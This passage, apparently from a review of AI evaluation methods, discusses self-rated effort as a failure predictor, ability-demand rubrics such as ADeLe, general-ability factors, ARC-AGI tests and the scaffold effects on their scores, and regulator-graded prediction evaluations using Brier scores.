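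For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best scale raised the average AUROC by 6.7 points over confidence for commercial models and 8.9 points for open ones. These gains are probably somewhat too high because they use whichever scale worked best for each model. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more useful on factual recall tasks. Ratings of pleasantness and similar scales added little. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the ratings as signals and don't claim that the models have any insight into themselves.

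The main ratings came after the model had answered, so they can help a user decide which answers to check, but not which tasks to give the model. The researchers report that ratings of effort and ability made in advance were also more reliable than confidence. Advance ratings need more testing on difficult work, since Akimitsu found that models' advance ratings of economics problems were only weakly related to the models' accuracy.

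One advantage of self-ratings over a trained assessor is that an evaluator can ask for them on a completely new task without any earlier results. But to turn a rating of 8 into a probability, the evaluator needs to know how often the model succeeded when it gave that rating before, and that rate may be different on the new task.

### Whether one good result on unfamiliar data predicts another

Developers often test a model on one dataset unlike its training data and treat a good score as a sign that it will cope with other unfamiliar data. Such data is "out of distribution" in the training sense, meaning that it is new to the model. Older work on images supports this inference. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images across many kinds of model, including for satellite and wildlife photographs.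 The correlation was weaker in some cases, such as images of tissue samples and some artificially distorted pictures.

This leaves open whether a model that does *better than expected* on one unfamiliar dataset will also do better than expected on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied this with a single language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few examples from one dataset and tested them on seven others. Here are the average accuracies of the largest models after training on the dataset SNLI, where guessing would give 50%:

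| Dataset | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models do about equally well on SNLI and MNLI. Someone who then tested them only on SciTail would choose OPT, even though it does no better than guessing on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues also compared versions of the same model saved at different points in its training. They first predicted each version's score on an unfamiliar dataset from its score on the familiar one. Suppose versions that score 85% on the familiar data usually score 70% on dataset A and 60% on dataset B. A version that scores 75% on A is then 5 points above expectation. The researchers checked whether versions that scored above expectation on A also tended to do so on B. The correlation between the differences from expectation on the two datasets is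 called a *partial correlation*.

The partial correlations between datasets followed no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. A surprisingly good result on one unfamiliar dataset therefore did not reliably predict a good result on another.

The experiment covers only one language task and two older model families. Versions saved during a single training run differ much less than separate models, so much of what remained after the adjustment may have been noise. The study gives good reason to test on several unfamiliar datasets, but it doesn't contradict the finding that models with better scores on familiar data usually do better on other data too.

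### One general ability?

Methods like the one tested on WILD work because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In WILD, a single factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation in results, and only two other factors are larger than random data would produce. Krumdick and colleagues see this as consistent with one general ability across benchmarks, like the general intelligence factor that psychologists find in people's test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index also assumes a single ability. The best argument for a general factor is that predictions relying heavily on it came within 7 points on tasks the new models hadn't taken.

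However, how much variation such a factor explains depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose every test score is the sum of a part that depends only on the model's size and an unrelated part for each test, which has a standard deviation of 1. In a sample that runs from tiny models to very large ones, the part due to size might have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between any two tests would then be 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and with many tests, one factor would explain about 90% of the variation. Among models of similar size, the part due to size might have a standard deviation of only 0.5 on the same tests. The correlation would then be 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, and the factor would explain about 20% of the variation.

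WILD is much closer to the first sample, since its models range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems. Kearns also found that the main factor on a public leaderboard appears to stand in for model size, which supports this objection. The general factor is therefore likely to be less useful for choosing between several leading models than the 70% suggests.

The choice of tests also matters. WILD consists mostly of short questions with clear answers, many of them multiple choice, so a factor drawn from them may partly reflect skill at that format. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that longer work, such as planning in many steps or using tools, may require abilities that their items don't measure well.

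The general factor describes how the tested models differed and helps predict the scores of similar models, but it is much weaker evidence about new kinds of models or work. Researchers could check this by fitting the factor only to models that don't reason at length and predicting the scores of those that do, or by fitting it only to short questions and predicting results on agent tasks. Large errors would show that the factor describes the sampled models and tests more than AI models in general.

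## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A general factor computed from past results can't show how hard an untried item is, and predictors that rely on an item's wording do badly on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues designed ADeLe, their collection of 16,108 rated items, to avoid both problems. They rate each item by the abilities it demands, using rubrics that apply to any text question. They then use a model's results to estimate how well it meets each kind of demand. If the rubrics capture what makes items hard, a predictor trained on chemistry and law questions should also work on questions about dates.

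### What the scales cover

Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover features that make an item harder without demanding more ability. *Atypicality* is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. *Volume* is how much work the item involves. A nineteenth rating, *unguessability*, runs from 0 to 100 and is lower for multiple-choice questions than for open ones.

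Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example items for each level. An item can be high on one scale and zero on another. In the Sally–Anne test from child psychology, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this item might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

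The researchers want a given level to mean the same on every scale, so they base the levels on how few people could solve an item. For a level 3 item, it should take a random sample of about 1,000 people to be 95% sure of including someone who can solve it, which means about one person in 330 can. At level 4, about one person in 3,300 should be able to. These are rules of thumb, and the researchers did not test the items on people.

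### How a language model rated the items

GPT-4o rated every item on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They first worked alone, then met to discuss any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales.

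These figures make the agreement look closer than it is, because the index penalises small differences only lightly. By the standard formula, two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83. One level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can solve an item, so the check is better at ruling out wild ratings than at showing that ratings are precise. Some large disagreements also remained. For example, the people gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for knowledge of applied science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

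Zhou and colleagues also repeated the ratings with other models. DeepSeek-V3's ratings (0.83) matched the human ratings almost as closely as GPT-4o's did, while those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.74) matched less closely. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's new ratings closely matched its old ones (0.92).

### From ratings to an ability profile

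To measure a model's logical reasoning, an evaluator would ideally use items that demand only logic, but such items are rare. Zhou and colleagues therefore use *dominant slices*. For level 3 of logic, they keep the items that demand level 3 in logic and at most level 3 in any other ability. They drop an item that demands level 3 in logic and level 5 in chemistry, because a model that fails it may just not know the chemistry.

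They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a success curve. Levels count equally in the fit, except that those with fewer than 100 items count less. They assume that every model fails at an imaginary level 20, and they give that point half the total weight. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 18 abilities form its *ability profile*.

The 15 models in the study come from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Their profiles show some patterns that would not be visible in average scores. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest on nearly every scale.

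High ability scores are less certain than low ones, because the collection has few good items at level 5 or above and the best models still solve many of those. A score above 5 is therefore an extrapolation that depends partly on the assumption that models fail at level 20.

### From a profile to a prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the use of a profile with a model that has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail, because its second ability is too low. The standard success curve, with a slope of 1, gives these chances if each ability were the only one that mattered:

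| Ability | Model's level | Item's demand | Difference | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The profile also helps explain what would improve the model's chance of success. If its second ability rose to 4, its chance on that row would be 50%. On an easier item that demanded only level 1 of the second ability, its chance would be 73%.

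An evaluator has to combine the four chances into a single forecast, and the result depends heavily on the method. If the weakest ability alone sets the forecast, it is 12%. An ordinary average gives 67%, and a geometric mean, which gives low values more influence, gives 52%.

Zhou and colleagues tested several such averages, with unguessability as an extra term. The one that ranked items best lies between the ordinary and the geometric mean. Without the unguessability term, it would give a chance of success of about 57% on this item, which the researchers used as an example of certain failure. Averaging over 18 abilities dilutes a weakness even more. If a model had a 90% chance on 17 abilities and 12% on the last, the geometric mean would be 80%.

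The formula had a weighted AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, which is respectable for a method with no training. The main results come from a different method.

The main predictor is a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an item's ratings, such as whether the item demands more than level 3 in logic, and ends with an estimated chance of success. The forest averages these estimates. Zhou and colleagues train a separate forest for each model on that model's successes and failures, so the forest can learn that one excessive demand is enough to cause failure. It makes its good predictions from the item's 19 ratings without using the model's ability profile, though the profile is useful for explaining results.

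### Results on familiar and new material

The researchers tested the forests in three settings. In the first, the test items came from tasks in the training data. In the second, they held out whole tasks, and in the third, whole benchmarks. They compared the forests with two predictors that work from the text of the question. One uses word embeddings, and its failure on new benchmarks was the earlier example of a predictor that looks good only on familiar tasks. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. The table also includes two much simpler sets of ratings from the study's supplement. All the figures are AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

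| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Text, with a fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | Below 0.75 |
| Text, with word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On new tasks, the ratings beat the fine-tuned model by only 0.02. Their advantage in calibration is larger. On familiar tasks, the forest's calibration error was about 0.01, against 0.04 for the fine-tuned model and 0.03 for the embeddings. It rose to 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, which is still low. On new tasks, the ratings would add little for someone who only wants to rank questions by risk, but they would help someone who needs realistic probabilities.

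The ratings also take little computing time to use once they exist. Training and testing a forest for one model took about four seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. But each new model first has to answer thousands of items. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller set of 6,179 items that gives similar ability profiles.

The last two rows show how well simpler information predicts performance. Atypicality, volume and unguessability don't describe abilities, yet they predict a good deal on familiar tasks. Unguessability wouldn't help an employer whose work contains no multiple-choice questions. But the method doesn't depend on these three ratings, since without them the AUROCs fall only to 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73.

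The researchers got the single rating by asking GPT-4o how difficult each question was, from 1 to 5. On familiar tasks, the full set of ratings does much better than the single rating (0.84 against 0.73). On new benchmarks, where predictions are most needed, the advantage shrinks from 0.11 to 0.05.

### The "88% accuracy" claim

Microsoft claims on its web page about ADeLe that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues report in *Nature* an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. Microsoft's figure is almost certainly this AUROC, which is neither an accuracy nor a result on new tasks.

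An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right. The accuracy can be estimated from a chart in the supplement, which gives the number of items in each range of predicted probability, from 469 below 10% to 5,615 above 90%. The predictions are well calibrated, so GPT-4o should solve about 95% of the items given a 95% chance of success. By this estimate, predicting the more likely outcome for each item would be right about 83% of the time. Always predicting success would be right 71% of the time, because GPT-4o solved 71% of the items.

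GPT-4o's AUROC is lower on new material. It is about 0.84 to 0.86 on new tasks and 0.79 to 0.82 on new benchmarks in the supplement's variants of the method that use most or all of the scales. Microsoft also describes the predictions as a comparison of a model's ability profile with a task's demands, but that description fits the averaging formula and not the random forest.

### Weaker predictions for reasoning models

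The averages over 15 models hide a large difference between two kinds of model. The AUROCs in the first three columns below come from a version of the method in which DeepSeek-V3 did the ratings, and its overall results are almost the same as the main ones. The last column uses only GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty. All the figures are from Zhou and colleagues:

| Model | Items solved | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | New benchmarks, single rating |
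|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 75% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On new benchmarks, predictions remain good for the first three models, which don't reason at length by default, but get much worse for the last four, which are reasoning models. For the three strongest models, the full set of ratings ranks items no better than the single question about difficulty. (The supplement's captions seem to swap the single rating's results on new tasks and new benchmarks, but the two sets are nearly the same.) The worse predictions for reasoning models are a serious weakness, since most leading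 models now reason at length.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why predictions weaken on new benchmarks. First, the 20 benchmarks don't cover enough combinations of demands, so a new benchmark may contain combinations that were missing from the forest's training data. Second, the benchmarks have too few very hard items, so the training data include few failures by the strongest models. The researchers expect broader and harder collections to fix both problems.

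The shortage of hard items may explain the results for o1, which failed only 16% of the items, but it can't explain those for R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B, the smallest reasoning model in the table. That model failed 44% of the items, far more than GPT-4o, and its AUROC still fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Gaps in coverage would affect every model, so they could explain the larger drop for reasoning models only if those models are also more sensitive to unusual combinations of demands, which Zhou and colleagues don't test.

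### Telling benchmarks apart or telling items apart

Even the better figures may overstate how well the method ranks items within a new benchmark. The researchers split data from 20 benchmarks into ten parts for testing, so each part probably contained about two benchmarks. A predictor can then do well just by recognising which benchmark is harder, as it can with pooled results on familiar benchmarks.

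GPT-4o solved 98.8% of TimeDial's easy questions about time and 34.4% of OmniMath's olympiad problems. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a predictor could assign one probability of success to every TimeDial question and a single lower probability to every OmniMath problem. It would have an AUROC of 0.86, although it couldn't distinguish any two items from the same benchmark. Most pairs of benchmarks differ less than these, so such a predictor would usually have a lower AUROC.

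Recognising that a whole benchmark is hard could help a firm decide which kinds of work to keep away from a model. But the firm would also want to know which contracts the model will misread, and the AUROC within a single held-out benchmark measures how well forecasts separate those contracts from the rest. The calibration error can also hide mistakes, because forecasts that are too high for one benchmark and too low for another can cancel out in the average.

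### Other objections and the replies to them

Several of the abilities overlap. Items that demand a lot of abstraction usually also demand a lot of logical reasoning and critical thinking, and two of these correlations exceed 0.8. Zhou and colleagues argue that two abilities are distinct if people can think of tasks that need much of one and little of the other. They attribute the correlations to their choice of benchmarks.

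This is a fair defence of the catalogue of scales but a weaker defence of the profiles. An item that demands level 4 in both logic and abstraction belongs to the dominant slices of both, so the two ability scores are calculated partly from the same answers. If a model fails many such items, both scores fall, even if it lacks only one of the abilities. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the slices may give poorly calibrated ability scores when few items isolate a single ability.

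Predictions on new benchmarks were almost as good with only six of the ratings (AUROC 0.74) as with all of them (0.75). The researchers keep the full set partly because different ratings matter for different models. For example, logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for the Llama models but wasn't among the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models.

GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test, which could make the method circular. If its ratings partly reflected which questions it tended to get wrong, its failures would be easier to predict than other models'. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, but it remained so when DeepSeek-V3 or the small Llama did the rating, so circularity can't be the main reason. Better raters may improve the method, since the average AUROC on new tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.76 with the small Llama's ratings.

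The choice of items may have made prediction easier. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 items and removed more than a quarter, mostly because GPT-4o judged them faulty, subjective or ambiguous, or because two language models didn't agree on a clear verdict about GPT-4o's answer. Results on hard-to-grade items could be harder to predict, even if, as they argue, such items aren't necessarily easier or harder to solve. Much real work is also ambiguous or hard to judge.

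Agent tasks are almost entirely missing. The items are text questions with answers that software can check, and the models answered without tools. No scale covers navigation, and none describes the scaffold or whether the model can ask for clarification, though both can change results at work. The researchers present the catalogue as a first version that others can extend to agents, images and robotics through a public platform. A new scale would need its own items and results before anyone could tell whether it improved predictions.

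The models are also old. The newest are o1, from December 2024 and run only at its low reasoning setting, and the distilled DeepSeek models, from January 2025. A leading model of late 2026 would probably fail so few of these items that a predictor would have little to learn from. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales above level 5, and argue that the existing ratings would stay valid. Microsoft says that GPT-5 also shows gains in logic, mathematics and understanding what users want, but gives no figures for how well the method predicts GPT-5's results.

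Results from other teams would be more convincing than further endorsements from the people who built the method. One of the paper's authors recommends the approach in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but admits to probably being somewhat biased. The author is especially hopeful about extending it from abilities to *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

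### Fixed rubrics or abilities inferred from data

The abilities and difficulties estimated with item response theory can change when researchers add new models. So can the results of factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities behind many scores. Zhou and colleagues point to two factor analyses of language models done only months apart. One found three abilities and the other found one, probably because they sampled different models.

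With fixed rubrics, an item's ratings don't change when the evaluator adds other items or models, and each model's estimated abilities depend only on its own answers. An evaluator can rate a new question before any model has tried it. This is the main advantage over the approach tested on WILD, which needed other models' answers to every item.

But that independence is only partial. Dominant slices depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection, so a different set of items could give the same model a different profile. The random forest also learns from the collection, as its weaker results on new benchmarks show.

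Fixed rubrics also have drawbacks. ADeLe uses thousands of answers from a new model, while the method tested on WILD needed only 16. Rubric writers also have to think of the relevant abilities in advance. None of the 18 scales would single out the word "data" in a spelling puzzle, or the bus problem in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounded a whole number up. A method that infers abilities from results can detect such a weakness if several models share it, even if nobody can name it.

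An older method from psychometrics, the *linear logistic test model*, combines the two approaches. Researchers rate each item's demands, then use people's results to estimate how much each demand adds to an item's difficulty. They can then estimate a new item's difficulty from its demands alone. But the method assumes that each test-taker has a single ability, so it can't represent a person or AI model that is strong in logic but weak in chemistry.

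### Calibrating the levels to people

The rule that each level should be reached by about a tenth as many people as the one below was only a guideline, and one of the researchers' examples doesn't fit it. Most children pass the Sally–Anne test by the age of five, so if the test belongs at level 4, that level can't mean that only one person in thousands would succeed. If the levels mean different things on different scales, a model that scores 4 for both logic and social understanding isn't necessarily equally good at both.

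Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to put the levels on a common human scale. Several of these researchers also worked on ADeLe. They collected questions with known human success rates from five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the UK Biobank study of British adults. They then had a language model rate the questions with the ADeLe rubrics.

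The people who took these tests don't represent the world's population, so the researchers had a language model adjust the results. For each question, it received the share of the group that answered correctly, a description of that group and a description of humanity as a whole. It then estimated what share of all people would succeed, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. The researchers convert that share into a level:

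level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

The base, B, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level, and the researchers estimate it separately for each scale. At level 3, one person in 1,000 would succeed if the base were 10, and one in 27 if it were 3. A model with an ability of 3 would be exceptional by human standards on the first scale but only good on the second.

To test the adjustment, Romero and colleagues gave the language model the results of one subgroup and had it predict those of the whole sample. They report that the best version of the method had low errors and mostly kept questions in the right order. After calibration, current AI systems were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

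This check is sensible, but generalizing from one group of test-takers to all test-takers is a much smaller step than the one the method relies on, which is from pupils in school to everyone alive, including people who never went to school. The language model's training data may also include published results for some of the questions. The highest levels, which are the ones that matter for the best models, are probably the least certain because school tests seldom include questions that only one pupil in thousands can answer.

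Another objection to a human scale is that people and models find different things hard. Romero and colleagues reply that human and model errors correlate when researchers choose a good measure of difficulty, and they cite METR's time horizons as an example. The evidence supports their claim across a wide range of difficulty, but much less for items within a single benchmark.

Calibration makes profiles easier to interpret, but it wouldn't improve the random forest's predictions. The forest's decision trees only split on whether a demand is above or below a cut-off, so renumbering the levels in the same order leaves the predictions the same. The averaging formula's predictions would change, because it subtracts each demand from the matching ability, and the difference depends on how the levels are spaced.

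## Tests made of unseen tasks, and tests of the predictions themselves

Forecasts based on ADeLe ratings still rely on results from public benchmarks that models may have been trained on. Other tests try to avoid this problem by using tasks that the models can't have been trained on. The simplest keep their items secret, while others replace them regularly. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each of its programming-contest problems appeared, so evaluators can use only those newer than a model's training data. LiveBench adds questions from recent sources such as mathematics competitions and news articles.

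Both methods make it harder for a model to reproduce memorized answers, but neither prevents it from being trained on similar items. A model trained on thousands of old contest problems may do well in this month's contest and still fail at programming work that no contest includes. As with any rebuilt test, scores may also drop just because the new items are harder.

### Skill that developers can buy

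In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. Its score on that task is then weak evidence of how well it would handle anything else.

Chollet uses chess as an example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other difficult things too. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers may have given it all of its skill. Chollet concludes that a test should measure *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how well a system learns new tasks given its prior knowledge and experience. If two systems reach the same score, but one needs ten million examples and the other needs a hundred, the second is more likely to do well on an unfamiliar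 task.

Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right thing to measure if the system only needs to do that exact task. A firm that only needs invoices sorted can test a model on invoices and ignore how it learned to sort them.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet used this argument to design a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and none requires language or facts about the world. In one task from the second version of the test, the test-taker must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it.

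In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain why they replaced the first version of the test. Its organisers had used the same 100 secret tasks in four competitions, and entrants had received an estimated 10,000 scores on them. One score reveals little about the tasks, but a team that keeps every change that raises its score will gradually adapt its system to those 100 tasks. Programs that simply searched through huge numbers of possible rules had also solved nearly half of the tasks.

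ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. Those tasks could leak because they pass through the companies' servers. The foundation keeps the fully private set for final scoring in its competition. The claim that people can solve 100% of the tasks is based on each task having been solved by at least two members of the public. Individuals solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

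Scores on each version started low and then rose quickly:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 88% (preview of OpenAI's o3, late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95% (OpenAI's own table, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold, September 2026) |

The organisers doubt that the rise on the first two versions was entirely due to better reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's colour code. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC material, but the organisers can't tell how much that raised its score.

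*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, explains how a model could prepare for secret tasks. Developers can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions with software, and then train it on the correct ones. After millions of these, most secret puzzles will resemble at least one practice puzzle. This is easier when the public and secret sets are closely matched, because a public set that is a good guide to the secret one is also good practice for it. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 kept the average human success rate within one percentage point across the sets so that a score on one would predict scores on the others.

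### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scaffolds

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. This time, the designers made the hidden games different from the public ones and harder. They also checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest that the games were too similar.

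A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model scores 25% on that level if it needs 20 actions and 1% if it needs 100. Later levels count more, and the designers cap the credit for beating the human baseline. A model could therefore get a total of 25% by finishing every level with twice the baseline number of actions, or by finishing only some levels but doing so efficiently.

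This formula comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting right answers does, but it still doesn't account for training. A model that had played a million similar games would need fewer actions on a new one and would be scored as more efficient. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared for the test, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation ran it in two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. These are some of the results on the semi-private games:

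| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of scaffold changed scores by more than 35 points at every setting. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official scaffold had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record got too long. OpenAI argues that the official scaffold's settings made Sol look much less able than it is in real products.

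As on coding tests, a fair comparison between models requires the same scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the two scores come from different scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Whether ARC scores predict other results

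The *ARC-AGI-3* paper claims that earlier versions of the test had predictive power. Language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI's first reasoning models arrived, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose at about the same time as AI coding tools became commercially successful. These are only two coincidences, picked out afterwards, and scores on many other tests rose in the same period. The paper doesn't measure how well a model's ARC score predicts its results elsewhere.

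Results within the ARC-AGI series suggest that a score predicts performance on only a narrow range of tasks. The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and designers. The *ARC Prize 2025* report also describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%, though perhaps not on the same tasks. The small network's higher score doesn't imply that it would be better at office work, since it can't use language.

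Scaffolds can also fail to transfer to new tasks. The foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tried them on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one of these scaffolds. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 did not carry over to all more ordinary tasks. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced, 61 on an index of many tests. Astra made up answers less often and did better on long knowledge work, but it did worse on customer service for banks and on scientific programming. On an index of coding agents, it tied with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. This evidence is limited because it covers few models and some of the tests may have been too easy to show an improvement.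 Artificial Analysis has since added harder tasks to its index.

### Two readings of the fast rise

On one reading, the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores reflects a real gain in the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, calls Astra a "meaningful step change". The best evidence for this reading is that the hidden games differ from the public ones and that Astra, run in the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

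On the other reading, developers have largely adapted their systems to a kind of test. Chollet and Knoop themselves think this partly explains the scores on the first two versions. For ARC-AGI-3, critics have focused on how companies run tests and report scores. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on claims about AGI, objects more broadly that the series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

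The two readings are compatible, since a model can become better at learning new games without becoming equally better at learning a new job. ARC Prize sees meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. A useful next test would be to give Sol and Astra unfamiliar tasks in a completely different format, such as learning an invented language from a few sentences, and see how much of the gain remains.

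### Grading the forecaster

When an AI system scores well on unfamiliar tasks, someone still has to judge what that score implies about the next unfamiliar task. ARC Prize's expectations show how hard this is. Before the launch, it expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the systems could finish. Another type of test measures such judgements directly.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, describes a *prediction evaluation*. Suppose a company asks a regulator to approve a new model and submits its test results. The regulator prepares a second set of tests, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the company without letting it run them. The company predicts which ones the model will pass. The regulator then runs the tests and grades the predictions. If the company does little better than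 chance, it evidently doesn't understand how its own results generalise, and the regulator could demand more testing or block the release.

Chan's example uses yes-or-no predictions and treats 50% accuracy as chance. That baseline is too low if the model nearly always fails, because a company that always said no would be right most of the time. Probabilities give the regulator more to grade, and the *Brier score* is a standard way to grade them:

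B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability of success, o is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) reports a score of 0.186 for an AI system's forecasts of world events.

Here are a company's forecasts for five new tasks, next to a simple rule that always predicts the model's earlier average of 60%:

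| Task | Company's forecast | Result | Company's squared error | Squared error of the 60% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a contract | 90% | Success | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Put events in order | 80% | Success | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Repair a spreadsheet | 60% | Failure | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Calculate a dose | 30% | Success | 0.49 | 0.16 |
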